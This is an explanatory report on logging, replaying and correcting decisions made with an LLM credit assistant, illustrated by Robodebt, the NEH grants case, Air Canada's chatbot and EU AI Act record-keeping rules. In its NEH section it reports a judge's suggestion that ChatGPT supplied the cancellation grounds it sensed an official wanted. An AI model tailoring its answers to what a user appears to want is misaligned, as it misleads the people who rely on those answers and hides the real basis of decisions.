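A year of the lender's records fits on a memory stick, which makes it easy to leak the incomes, bank statements and credit histories of everyone who applied. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to minimise personal content, prefer metadata to raw text, and redact or aggregate what they keep. That protects applicants from leaks, but it also limits what the lender can do for them after a mistake. With the income and the memory note redacted, the team could not replay the March request or find out what was wrong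 with it.

If a lender keeps full text for only a 10% sample of applications, it can usually estimate how common a fault is. But if one applicant complains, there is a 90% chance that the lender has no text for that application.

Storing the two kinds of data separately works better. The lender can keep the identifiers, times and hashes for many years, and put the full text in an encrypted store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. The hash chain contains only the hash of the text, so it still passes its checks after the lender deletes the text.

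Hashes of short items need extra protection. Someone who knows that a field contains the hash of a monthly income could hash every whole number up to 20,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the item before hashing it, and deleting that number when it deletes the text.

How long to keep the text depends on how long it takes people to discover mistakes. CEN's draft applies this principle to irreversible harm by requiring logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The March applicant complained after three months, so a 30-day limit would have been too short. Other borrowers may not run into trouble until the second year. But data protection law in the UK and the EU requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. If the lender chooses two years, it should be able to show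 from its own complaints that a one-year limit would miss a substantial share of them.

Access to the trail needs limits as well. The people who edit prompts should not be able to alter it, and an investigator looking into one complaint doesn't need to read 4,000 applications. Overly strict limits can slow down debugging, as Anthropic's privacy controls did in 2025. Ojewale and colleagues suggest the trail also record who viewed or exported evidence, and they warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers or users. The lender's records, for example, show how quickly each loan officer accepts a recommendation. Investigators need this, but a manager could also use it to rank officers by speed, which would encourage them to stop checking the recommendations.

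### The provider's copy

The lender can't rely on its provider to keep the text. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted API inputs and outputs after 30 days, so it would have deleted text from March before a complaint in June.

A copyright case showed that a provider may also have to keep data for much longer than its customers expect. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence of how it used their articles, and they worried that relevant conversations were being deleted. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

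The order covered chats that users had deleted. It applied to consumer accounts and most API customers. It did not apply to ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers or to API customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

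The parties then argued over access. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Both sides had a point. Nobody can measure how often a model reproduces articles if chats are deleted after 30 days, but most of the preserved chats had nothing to do with journalism. A random sample would have been enough to measure frequency. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, typically varying by only about 14 through chance. Preserving only a sample from May onwards would have affected far fewer people, though it would probably have missed rare examples that the publishers wanted to cite individually.

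If a lender had used OpenAI's API that summer without a no-storage agreement, OpenAI would have kept its applicants' data for months beyond the usual limit. The lender could not have counted on using that data to answer a complaint, because OpenAI held it separately for the lawsuit. Deployers therefore have to keep the records they need themselves and tell their customers that a provider's deletion period can change.

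Some facts, such as which server handled a request and what was in its cache, never reach the deployer. The provider's request identifier links the two companies' records. If the deployer saves it, the provider can look up which server produced a particular answer, as long as the provider still has the log.

When a provider won't share its raw logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest using signed pointers. With each answer, the provider could supply a digitally signed reference to its log entry and a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash of the server's configuration. The lender would store this with its record. In a later dispute, an auditor could ask the provider for the full entry and check that it matched the signed reference. The provider would have to keep the entry for as long as the lender's customers might complain. If it deleted the entry after 30 days, an auditor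 could confirm only that the entry had existed.

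## How are the affected decisions found and put right?

In July 2026, the lender discovers another fault. An employee tidying the system prompt has deleted the instruction to refer applications when staff cannot easily verify the income. The edited prompt, version 47, went live before opening on Monday 13 July. On Wednesday evening, an underwriter says that fewer self-employed applicants than usual have come through for checking. By then the assistant has answered 12,000 applications under the faulty prompt.

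The lender now needs a lookback, which is a review of past decisions to find and correct the ones a fault affected. It has to stop the fault, save the evidence, establish the exposure window and list the applications that fell within it. It then has to replay those applications, have people review the doubtful ones, correct the wrong decisions and tell the applicants.

Australia carried out one of the largest corrections of this kind after a much simpler program, Robodebt, repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The program checked for welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, so the welfare agency, Services Australia, often spread a total evenly over the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second could appear to have earned A$1,000 in all 26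 fortnights. The agency would then claim back benefits the person had correctly received while out of work.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November 2019. In May 2020 it promised refunds for about 470,000 debts, at an estimated cost of A$721 million, according to iTnews' *Govt to pay back $721m wrongly raised through robodebt*. Those debts affected 373,000 people, nestegg reported. The ombudsman, Manthorpe (2021), examined the correction in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* and considered the refunds mostly well run, but found serious problems in the steps before them.

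### Stopping the fault and saving the evidence

The lender can stop the fault most quickly by restoring version 46. Before doing so, it should copy version 47 and the rest of the live configuration, because investigators will need to run the faulty prompt again.

A rollback can go wrong in several ways. The staff on duty may lack permission to do it. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would list who can roll a system back, so the lender would know whom to call. Undoing version 47 may also remove a change the lender needs, such as a new maximum loan. Sessions that loan officers left open overnight may still use the faulty prompt on Thursday morning. The lender can check by searching new records for the faulty configuration's hash. The exposure window ends with the last answer that carries that hash, which may come after the rollback.

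If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, Monday's logs will be deleted on 12 August. The lender should ask the provider to keep them, and should suspend automatic deletion of its own records from the three days.

The assistant's memory also now holds notes from the 12,000 applications, and some of them wrongly imply that an income needed no check. The fault will spread to later applications if the assistant keeps using these notes, but if the lender deletes them at once, it can no longer tell which later answers they influenced. The lender should copy all the notes and then block the assistant from reading them until the review is over. Copies of the notes may also exist in customer files, or among the past applications that the lender uses to test new prompts.

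Fixing the prompt does not stop the consequences of earlier answers. After November 2019, Services Australia kept collecting each existing debt until staff worked out whether it relied on averaging. The debts also barred people from taking advances on their benefits until the agency cleared them. Manthorpe argued that the agency should have paused all the debts, because a short delay in collecting a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an invalid one. The agency replied that its software could not do this without also pausing any other debts the same person owed.

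Some people had also set up payments through their banks, which the agency could not cancel for them. By September 2020, it had identified 5,833 people who had kept paying debts based on averaging.

The lender would make a similar mistake if it restored the prompt on Wednesday evening and paid out the week's loans on Thursday. It should hold the payments that depend on a "proceed" from those three days. Even a few days' delay could hurt a borrower who needs the money, so the review should start with those applications.

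### Listing the exposed decisions

The lender can find the exposed applications by searching the database for the hash of the faulty configuration. The search returns 12,000 records. If the provider billed for more requests than that, the lender has to use its application files to find the unrecorded ones.

Most of these recommendations would have been the same under the correct prompt. After the typing mistake in March, the lender could narrow the list to applicants between the two limits. It cannot do that in July, because the application form has no field for whether staff can easily verify the income.

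Services Australia's system did not record whether a debt relied on averaging, so staff had to examine the debts one by one. They started with people whose recorded earnings were identical for at least 90% of the period, because averaging produces that pattern.

The first search also started from too late a date. In February 2020, the agency added debts from the year before its online system launched in July 2016, when staff were doing by hand what the system later automated. It also added debts that the search had missed because of technical limits. These additions included more than 97,000 debts based on averaging. Other organisations could make the same mistake if they date a fault from a software launch without checking when staff began applying the rule.

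The sorting took about six months. Even then, the number of affected debts rose from 470,000 in May 2020 to 525,648 in August, about 70% of the debts raised under the program. In June, the agency estimated that it might have missed between 2,000 and 6,000 debts, though Manthorpe could not establish how it had reached those figures. By October it had found 113 of the missed debts, so either the estimate was much too high or most of them had still not been found.

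Staff had recorded a category for each debt but not the evidence for that category, which made their work harder to check. Manthorpe concluded that a reliable indicator of how the agency had calculated each debt would have saved much of the manual effort. For the lender, the configuration hash serves as this kind of indicator.

### Replaying the list

The lender reruns all 12,000 applications with the deleted instruction restored and everything else as it was, including the credit bureau's replies. The only other change is to correct any faulty memory notes from Monday that Tuesday applications drew on, because otherwise the rerun would reproduce part of the fault. In 540 cases, the new recommendation differs from the recorded one.

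Some of these 540 recommendations would have differed anyway, because the model's answers vary from run to run. To measure this variation, the lender replays the list under the faulty prompt. This time 180 recommendations differ from the record, and the deleted instruction cannot be the reason because it was missing both times. The lender therefore estimates that the fault changed 540 − 180 = 360 recommendations. Chance typically moves this estimate by about √(540 + 180), or 27, so the true figure is probably between 310 and 410.

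The lender should run both replays in the same week. That way, any change the provider has made to its servers since July will affect both counts and should largely cancel out.

It also helps to count the two directions separately:

| Change from the record to the replay | Correct prompt | Faulty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" to "refer" | 460 | 90 |
| "Refer" to "proceed" | 80 | 90 |
| All differences | 540 | 180 |
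| Net increase in referrals | 380 | 0 |

The net increase of 380 is slightly higher than the excess of 360 because the excess misses some of the fault's effect. Suppose the model lets an application through half the time with the faulty prompt but always refers it with the correct one. A replay with either prompt will differ from the recorded decision half the time, so this application adds nothing to the excess, even though the fault gave it an even chance of skipping the check.

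Neither figure shows which applicants were affected. When an application changes from "proceed" to "refer", the fault may have removed the check, or the case may be borderline enough to go either way under both prompts, so all 540 have to go to an underwriter.

Some affected applications will not be among the 540. For example, the faulty prompt may have let through an application that the correct prompt would refer four times out of five. A replay with the correct prompt still has a one-in-five chance of returning "proceed", and if it does, the lender will wrongly count the application as unaffected.

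Replaying each application five times helps with both problems. This application has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of getting "proceed" in all five runs. If the lender flags applications where at least three of the five runs disagree with the record, it catches 94% of cases like this one. The rule also reduces false alarms. Suppose an application has a recorded "proceed" and gets "refer" one time in ten under either prompt. A single replay would flag it 10% of the time, while the three-in-five rule would flag it less than 1% of the time.

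Running the whole list five times takes 60,000 requests, as many as the lender normally sends in 15 working days. More runs give a better estimate of how each prompt tends to treat an application, but if the correct prompt refers an application half the time, no number of runs can establish whether it would have done so on the day.

### Reviewing the cases

Underwriters should judge the applications against the lending policy rather than the replay, because the model still makes ordinary mistakes under the correct prompt. They should decide before they see either recommendation, so that neither sways them. At 20 minutes each, 540 applications take 180 hours, or about a week for five people.

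The underwriters should also check a random sample of the 11,460 applications where the replay matched the record. If they check 300 and find no missed referrals, the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean as many as 115 missed referrals.

Massachusetts also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly chosen batches after a fault in the AI program that scores essays in its school tests. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and the testing contractor rescored the affected essays.

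People were already scoring 10% of the essays as a check on the program. If that sample was random, it included about 140 of the affected essays, yet a teacher in Lowell was the one who reported the problem in July. A district official then re-marked one of that school's essays from zero to six out of seven. The school could object in time because the state sends districts preliminary results before it reports final scores. In a lookback, people who know a case may also notice an error that a sample missed.

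### When the model or the records are gone

If nobody had noticed the July fault until January, after the provider had retired the model, the lender could not have replayed the applications. It could still have estimated the total number of missed referrals from its records. Suppose the assistant referred 20% of applications in the weeks before and after the fault, but only 17% of the 12,000 it handled during the three days. That is 0.03 × 12,000 = 360 fewer referrals than expected. Random variation makes this estimate uncertain by about 90 either way, and a change in the mix of applicants could bias it.

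To find individual cases, the lender could run both prompts on the successor model and start with the applications where the results differ. This would help identify applications whose results depend on the deleted instruction, but it wouldn't show what the old model did with them. If the recorded inputs are missing as well, someone has to reassess the original application files against the policy.

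In some fields, people can check an output without knowing anything about the configuration. Published reviews of past language model outputs are hard to find, but the clearest one used this kind of check. A lawyer at the American firm Butler Snow put false citations from ChatGPT into two court filings in Alabama. Butler Snow (2025) told the court that it then searched for other false citations in every case in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court where the lawyers involved had appeared since April 2023.

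Forty of those cases contained citations to check. The firm's own lawyers went through all of them, and the firm hired Morgan Lewis, another law firm, to repeat the work independently. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Neither team found any more invented citations, and the firm reported the results 12 days after the court hearing.

The reviewers did not need the old prompts because they could check whether a cited case existed and supported the argument. Their findings are good evidence about those filings, but they do not cover the firm's other lawyers or other courts. The judge still removed three of the firm's lawyers from the case, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

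Another solution is to correct every exposed decision. Australia refunded Robodebt debts in full even when averaging accounted for only part of them. Some people probably got back money they owed, but the agency did not have to recalculate each debt before paying. If the lender sent all 12,000 applications to underwriters, the review would take 4,000 hours instead of 180. A full review may be the only fair option if the lender has neither a working model nor usable records.

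A court can also reverse many decisions at once. In May 2026, an American judge ordered the National Endowment for the Humanities to reinstate more than 1,400 grants, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). Officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. The judge found the cancellations unconstitutional, so nobody had to work out which projects the model had misclassified. By the end of June, the agency had offered to reinstate the grants, as Times Higher Education reported in *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026).

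### Correcting the decisions and telling people

Suppose the underwriters conclude that 130 of the 540 applicants should not have been offered their loans. The lender can make a new decision on any loan it has not yet paid out. If it has paid out, demanding the money back would hurt the borrower further, so it could lower the repayments and refund interest and fees. It should offer this to every borrower among the 130 who has received the money, even though some may have got "proceed" through ordinary noise rather than the configuration error. The lender cannot tell which cases the error caused, and the borrowers need the same help either way.

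Some mistakes are easier to reverse. The US immigration agency ICE used an AI tool to find recruits with police experience, who could take a shorter training course. Officials told NBC News that the tool had flagged anyone with the word "officer" on their résumé, including compliance officers (*ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices*, 2026). Staff noticed after more than a month and began reviewing new recruits' résumés by hand. A government spokesperson said about 200 recruits then reported for full training. ICE could provide the missing training because it still employed them.

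Former customers are harder to reach. Services Australia paid refunds automatically to current customers, but asked former ones to confirm their bank details online. In November 2020, 54 of the 5,833 people with private payment arrangements were still paying and had not received a refund.

The agency also initially refused refunds to people who had appealed to a tribunal without winning completely, because it could not change the tribunal's decisions. About 1,400 people had appealed against debts based on averaging. Manthorpe argued that people who had appealed should not be worse off than those who never had. For the same reason, the lender should reopen any complaints it has already rejected about July's recommendations.

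For six months after the November 2019 announcement, Services Australia published only a short website message and did not contact affected people directly about the review. Manthorpe thought it should have written immediately to everyone with a debt under the program to say that a review was under way, that they did not need to do anything, and roughly when they would hear more. Once refunds began, the agency wrote to people who were due a refund, but others could not tell whether staff had checked their debts or overlooked them.

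The lender could send all 12,000 applicants a short notice with a simple way to request a check. This would worry many people whose recommendations were right, but if the lender wrote only to the 540, anyone the replay missed might never know to ask for a review. The lender could then send individual results to the people whose cases it reviewed.

Those letters should explain whether a correction is final. Services Australia could still raise a new debt for the same period using payslips or bank statements, but its refund letters did not mention this. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds*, the agency promised not to use refunds to pay off other welfare debts unless the person asked.

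Refunds returned people's money but did not compensate them for the harm of being pursued for it. Some had gone without food, and some had died by suicide. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people in June 2026, an average of A$3,800 each. This was in addition to an earlier settlement of A$112 million. In total, Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

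The new payments are due before the end of 2026, seven years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a planned law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the income-test exemption, the welfare system could treat the compensation as income and reduce recipients' benefits again.

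## What makes a decision defensible before a regulator or court?

If the lender rejects the March borrower's complaint, the borrower can take it to an ombudsman or a court. The lender could then try to show that it followed an authorised process, in which the right people approved the configuration and carried out the required checks. It could instead give the reasons for this particular recommendation, or show that the recommendation was right under its lending policy and the law.

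A decision can meet one of these standards and fail the others. The lender followed its process when a colleague approved the prompt with the mistyped 53% limit, but it still got wrong recommendations. The assistant might also refer an application because it mistook a monthly income for a yearly one. If staff could not have verified that income anyway, the recommendation is right but the reason is wrong.

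### Process or reasons?

Ojewale and colleagues say accountability requires identifiable people, someone who can question them, and possible consequences, all supported by records. None of this requires explaining how the model calculated its output, and they argue for examining the process around very large models because the models themselves are hard to interpret. In one of their hypothetical cases, an assistant drafts doctors' visit notes, and a hospital later finds delays in following up abnormal test results. Its investigators need to know which version was live, how the templates changed, and how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits. With those records, the hospital could hold someone responsible for expanding the tool too quickly, even if nobody learns why the model left out a recommendation.

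The best reply is that good controls don't help a person whose case went wrong anyway. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who cannot see how a company reached a decision cannot detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome. The March borrower would have recognised at once that the memory note was false, but the staff who approved the prompt never saw the note.

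However, if "income appears stable" was not the real reason, a borrower who relies on it may contest the wrong point or give up. It would be more useful to tell the borrower what information the assistant used, which rule applied, and what change would have altered the result. The borrower can check the information, and the lender can test the rest by replaying the request. Process records are enough to judge a company's controls, but a person who has lost something should also get this kind of explanation, which the company can give only if it kept the records.

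### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Under the Act, "provider" covers more than the company that supplies the model. A lender that builds its own credit assistant on a rented model would probably count as both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

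The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the EU AI Act's rule that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a lender has to work out for itself that it should save memory notes.

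Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different rule. Financial institutions that already have record-keeping duties keep the logs with their other regulatory documents, according to the Future of Life Institute. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*.

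Keeping logs for six months would have covered the March complaint, but many disputes take longer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the EU's AI Office five years to impose penalties in the cases it handles directly. For a continuing infringement, the five years start when the infringement ends. A company that deletes its logs after six months could face a penalty four years later without the logs it needs to defend itself. The AI Office can order a company to keep documents, but only if they still exist.

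These duties do not apply yet. The omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

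Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. If a company put a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change the system's design afterwards. The lender's current assistant could therefore stay exempt for years. Correcting a number in the prompt would hardly count as a significant change, but replacing the model might. The lender would need its own record of changes to show whether the Act applied. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

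### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including decisions that a human makes with AI's help. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

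Its starting date is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, and the omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is high-risk for this purpose until December 2027, so an applicant seeking an explanation today would do better to rely on data protection law.

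Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. If the company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

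The Court answered that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the further requirement that the explanation be concise, intelligible and easy to access, which a complicated formula would not meet. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

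If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine the material in private and decide how much the person affected by the decision may see, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes. A lender that rents a model might consider its own system prompt a trade secret, but the provider's routing and weights are secret even from the lender.

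After a configuration error, the principle "actually applied" can differ from the one in the lender's policy. During the three days of the error in March, the assistant applied a limit of 53% instead of the policy's 35%. A lender that quoted the 35% in response to an access request about a decision from those days would be giving a false explanation. To explain the decision correctly, it would need the prompt used on the day the decision was made.

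A lending decision may count as fully automated even if the assistant only makes recommendations. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In the March record, the loan officer accepted the recommendation less than two minutes after the assistant produced it, with no underwriter involved. The applicant could use a log like that to help show that the human review was a formality.

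These GDPR rules may change because the Commission has proposed amendments to the regulation, which were still under negotiation when the AI omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What lenders owe borrowers in the UK and the US

British courts may consider EU rulings from 2025 but do not have to follow them. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than EU law does, if companies tell people about these decisions and let them contest the result and get a human to intervene.

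For the March borrower, lending rules are more useful than data protection law. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, requires them to assess whether a borrower can afford a loan and to keep records showing that the assessment was reasonable. A borrower can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service within six years. The ombudsman would ask what checks the lender made, so the missing income check would matter more than how the model worked.

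Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and citing its internal standards or a low score is not enough. The lender must also keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months.

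A model's one-line reason is a risky basis for such a notice. Suppose an American lender lets its assistant refuse loans, and the assistant gives the reason "income appears unstable". If removal tests later show that the applicant's postcode led to the refusal, the notice was false, and the lender may also have a discrimination problem. The lender is much safer if an underwriter makes every refusal and records the grounds. But the underwriter needs to work from the documents, because grounds taken from the model's summary could repeat its mistakes.

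These notices would not have helped the March borrower even in the United States, because the lender approved the loan. Laws that require reasons mostly protect people who are turned down. The July fault instead let people borrow money they might not be able to repay, and no notice would have alerted them.

### How 3,700 documents changed the grants case

Records were decisive in the dispute over the American humanities grants that a judge ordered the government to reinstate in May 2026. In spring 2025, Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) ran one prompt on the descriptions of 1,162 grants, according to the exhibit list in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*. The prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked ChatGPT for a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters.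 Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor the colleague who led the review read the grant applications.

When grant recipients sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision. None of them showed who had chosen the grants, what the criteria were, or that anyone had used AI. The court ordered a proper search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. They included a spreadsheet with the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers, so the judge could read each explanation next to the description that had prompted it.

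In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) goes through many of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and had found inclusivity in a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps. The termination letters went out in the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. He had not known that ChatGPT was used, and he agreed in testimony that some of the explanations did not support cancelling a grant.

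The same judge ruled on the case before and after the new documents came out, which shows the difference they made. In 2025, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations on free-speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked the authority to terminate the grants. The plaintiffs later proved this with the emails, spreadsheets and testimony. The law gave power over these grants to the agency's chairperson, but McDonald had asked DOGE to spare some of them and had written to Fox that the decision was DOGE's.

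The government therefore failed to show an authorised process. It had a written reason for each grant that ChatGPT flagged, but could not identify a case in which Fox had disagreed with the reason and kept the grant. McMahon also held that cancelling grants for expressing a viewpoint violated the First Amendment, so the terminations would have been unlawful even if the model had identified every DEI project correctly.

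The government also argued that ChatGPT, not government officials, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because the officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The ruling concerns constitutional law, but a private company would have trouble using the same excuse in court.

McMahon's opinion is more speculative about why the model behaved as it did, suggesting that ChatGPT may have sensed that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation and supplied them. The prompt's wording is a simpler explanation, since almost any work of history relates "at all" to somebody's identity or culture. Rerunning the descriptions with a stricter question could have tested this, but the case did not depend on the answer.

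The government appealed on 6 July 2026. According to ACLS, one of the organisations that sued, the government must comply with the ruling in the meantime.

### Blaming the chatbot, trusting the computer

In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had written and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

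Moffatt, the customer, had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the screenshot was the best evidence available. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a company that keeps no logs should expect screenshots to settle such disputes, even screenshots that leave out the rest of the conversation.

In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office held the records and used the computer's output against people who could not inspect it. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, after the Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Bugs in Horizon could create such shortfalls. Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that computers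 worked unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, which the defendants had no way to get.

That evidence was in the error logs of Fujitsu, which ran Horizon. The logs helped a group of branch operators win a civil case in 2019. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and condemned the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with the software. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by law in 2024. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how criminal courts should treat evidence from software.

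A presumption that a computer works properly suits language models even less than it suits accounting software. The lender's assistant was working properly, in the ordinary sense, for the three days its prompt contained the wrong limit. An applicant would need to see the prompt to challenge the assistant's output.

### American rules on machine-generated evidence

In the United States, a party that relies on a computer system's output usually has to show first that the evidence is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party can do this with evidence that describes the process and shows that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. For example, a saved recommendation from the lender's assistant could be authentic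 but wrong.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the standard for expert testimony. The rule would apply when someone offers the evidence without an expert witness and a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* includes the text, which exempts basic scientific instruments. A court would have to consider, among other things, whether the output rested on sufficient facts and whether the method was reliable and reliably applied. For a language model, this would mean examining the prompt and the input.

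The rule is a long way from taking effect. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. A year later, the committee decided not to advance it. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules cover complex computer analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

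For now, an American lender that wants to use replays in court would do best to call a witness who can explain them. A report that "proceed" appeared in 20 of 100 runs means little unless the witness can testify that the runs used the March prompt, input and model.

### Outside auditors

A customer, a regulator or a judge may not trust records that only the company has checked. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised outside checks under an accord with the White House that Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum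 standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

The published commitments focus on how models behave, for instance on keeping them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They do not mention keeping records of individual answers or showing those records to customers. An auditor might catch a fault like Anthropic's misrouting if the provider hired them to examine how it releases changes to its servers. The lender would need its own auditor to check its prompts and approvals.

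### One fault and many claims

When one configuration error harms many people, the amount the company's insurer pays may depend on whether their complaints count as one claim or many. Liability policies usually make the company pay the first part of each claim (the excess) and cap what the insurer pays. Many also have an aggregation clause, which treats claims that share a cause as one.

Suppose the 130 borrowers who should not have been offered loans in July each claim £3,000, and the lender's policy has an excess of £10,000 and a limit of £1 million per claim. If each complaint is a separate claim, all of them fall below the excess and the insurer pays nothing. If they are one claim, the total is £390,000 and the insurer pays £380,000. When each claim is larger, the lender can recover more if they are separate. For 50 claims of £40,000, the insurer would pay £1.5 million (50 × £30,000)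 if they were separate, but only the £1 million limit if they were combined.

The wording of an insurance clause can decide whether many claims count as one. In 2003, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered about 22,000 claims over badly sold pensions, which had cost the Lloyds TSB group more than £125 million. No claim exceeded £35,000, and the excess was £1 million per claim, so the insurers would have to pay only if the claims were combined. The group argued that all the claims came from its failure to train its sales staff properly. But the clause combined only claims that resulted from a single act or omission, or a related series of them. The court held that each customer's claim came from the bad advice that customer had received, so the insurers did not have to pay.

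An insurer could similarly argue that each unsuitable loan was a separate failure. The lender would be in a better position than Lloyds TSB, because it can point to a single edit, version 47 of its prompt, and show which applications ran under it. A clause that combines claims with the same "originating cause" would also help, since courts read those words more broadly. But the lender cannot tell from the replays which individual loans the edit caused, so the insurer could still dispute some of them.

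### What the lender could prove

How much the lender can prove about the March recommendation depends on what it kept:

| Records kept | Authorised process | Reasons | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record of the answer and of changes | Version 32 was live and approved; no underwriter saw the application | The false memory note raised the chance of "proceed" from 5% to 20% | No: nobody had verified the income, so the policy required "refer" |
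| Times, configuration hashes and outputs, but no input text | The same | The general rules in the prompt, but nothing about the note | No, judging by the loan file |
| The loan file only | Nothing about the configuration | Only what the policy required | No, judging by the loan file |

AI records are needed most to show the reasons for the decision and least to show whether it was right, since anyone with the loan file and the policy can check that.

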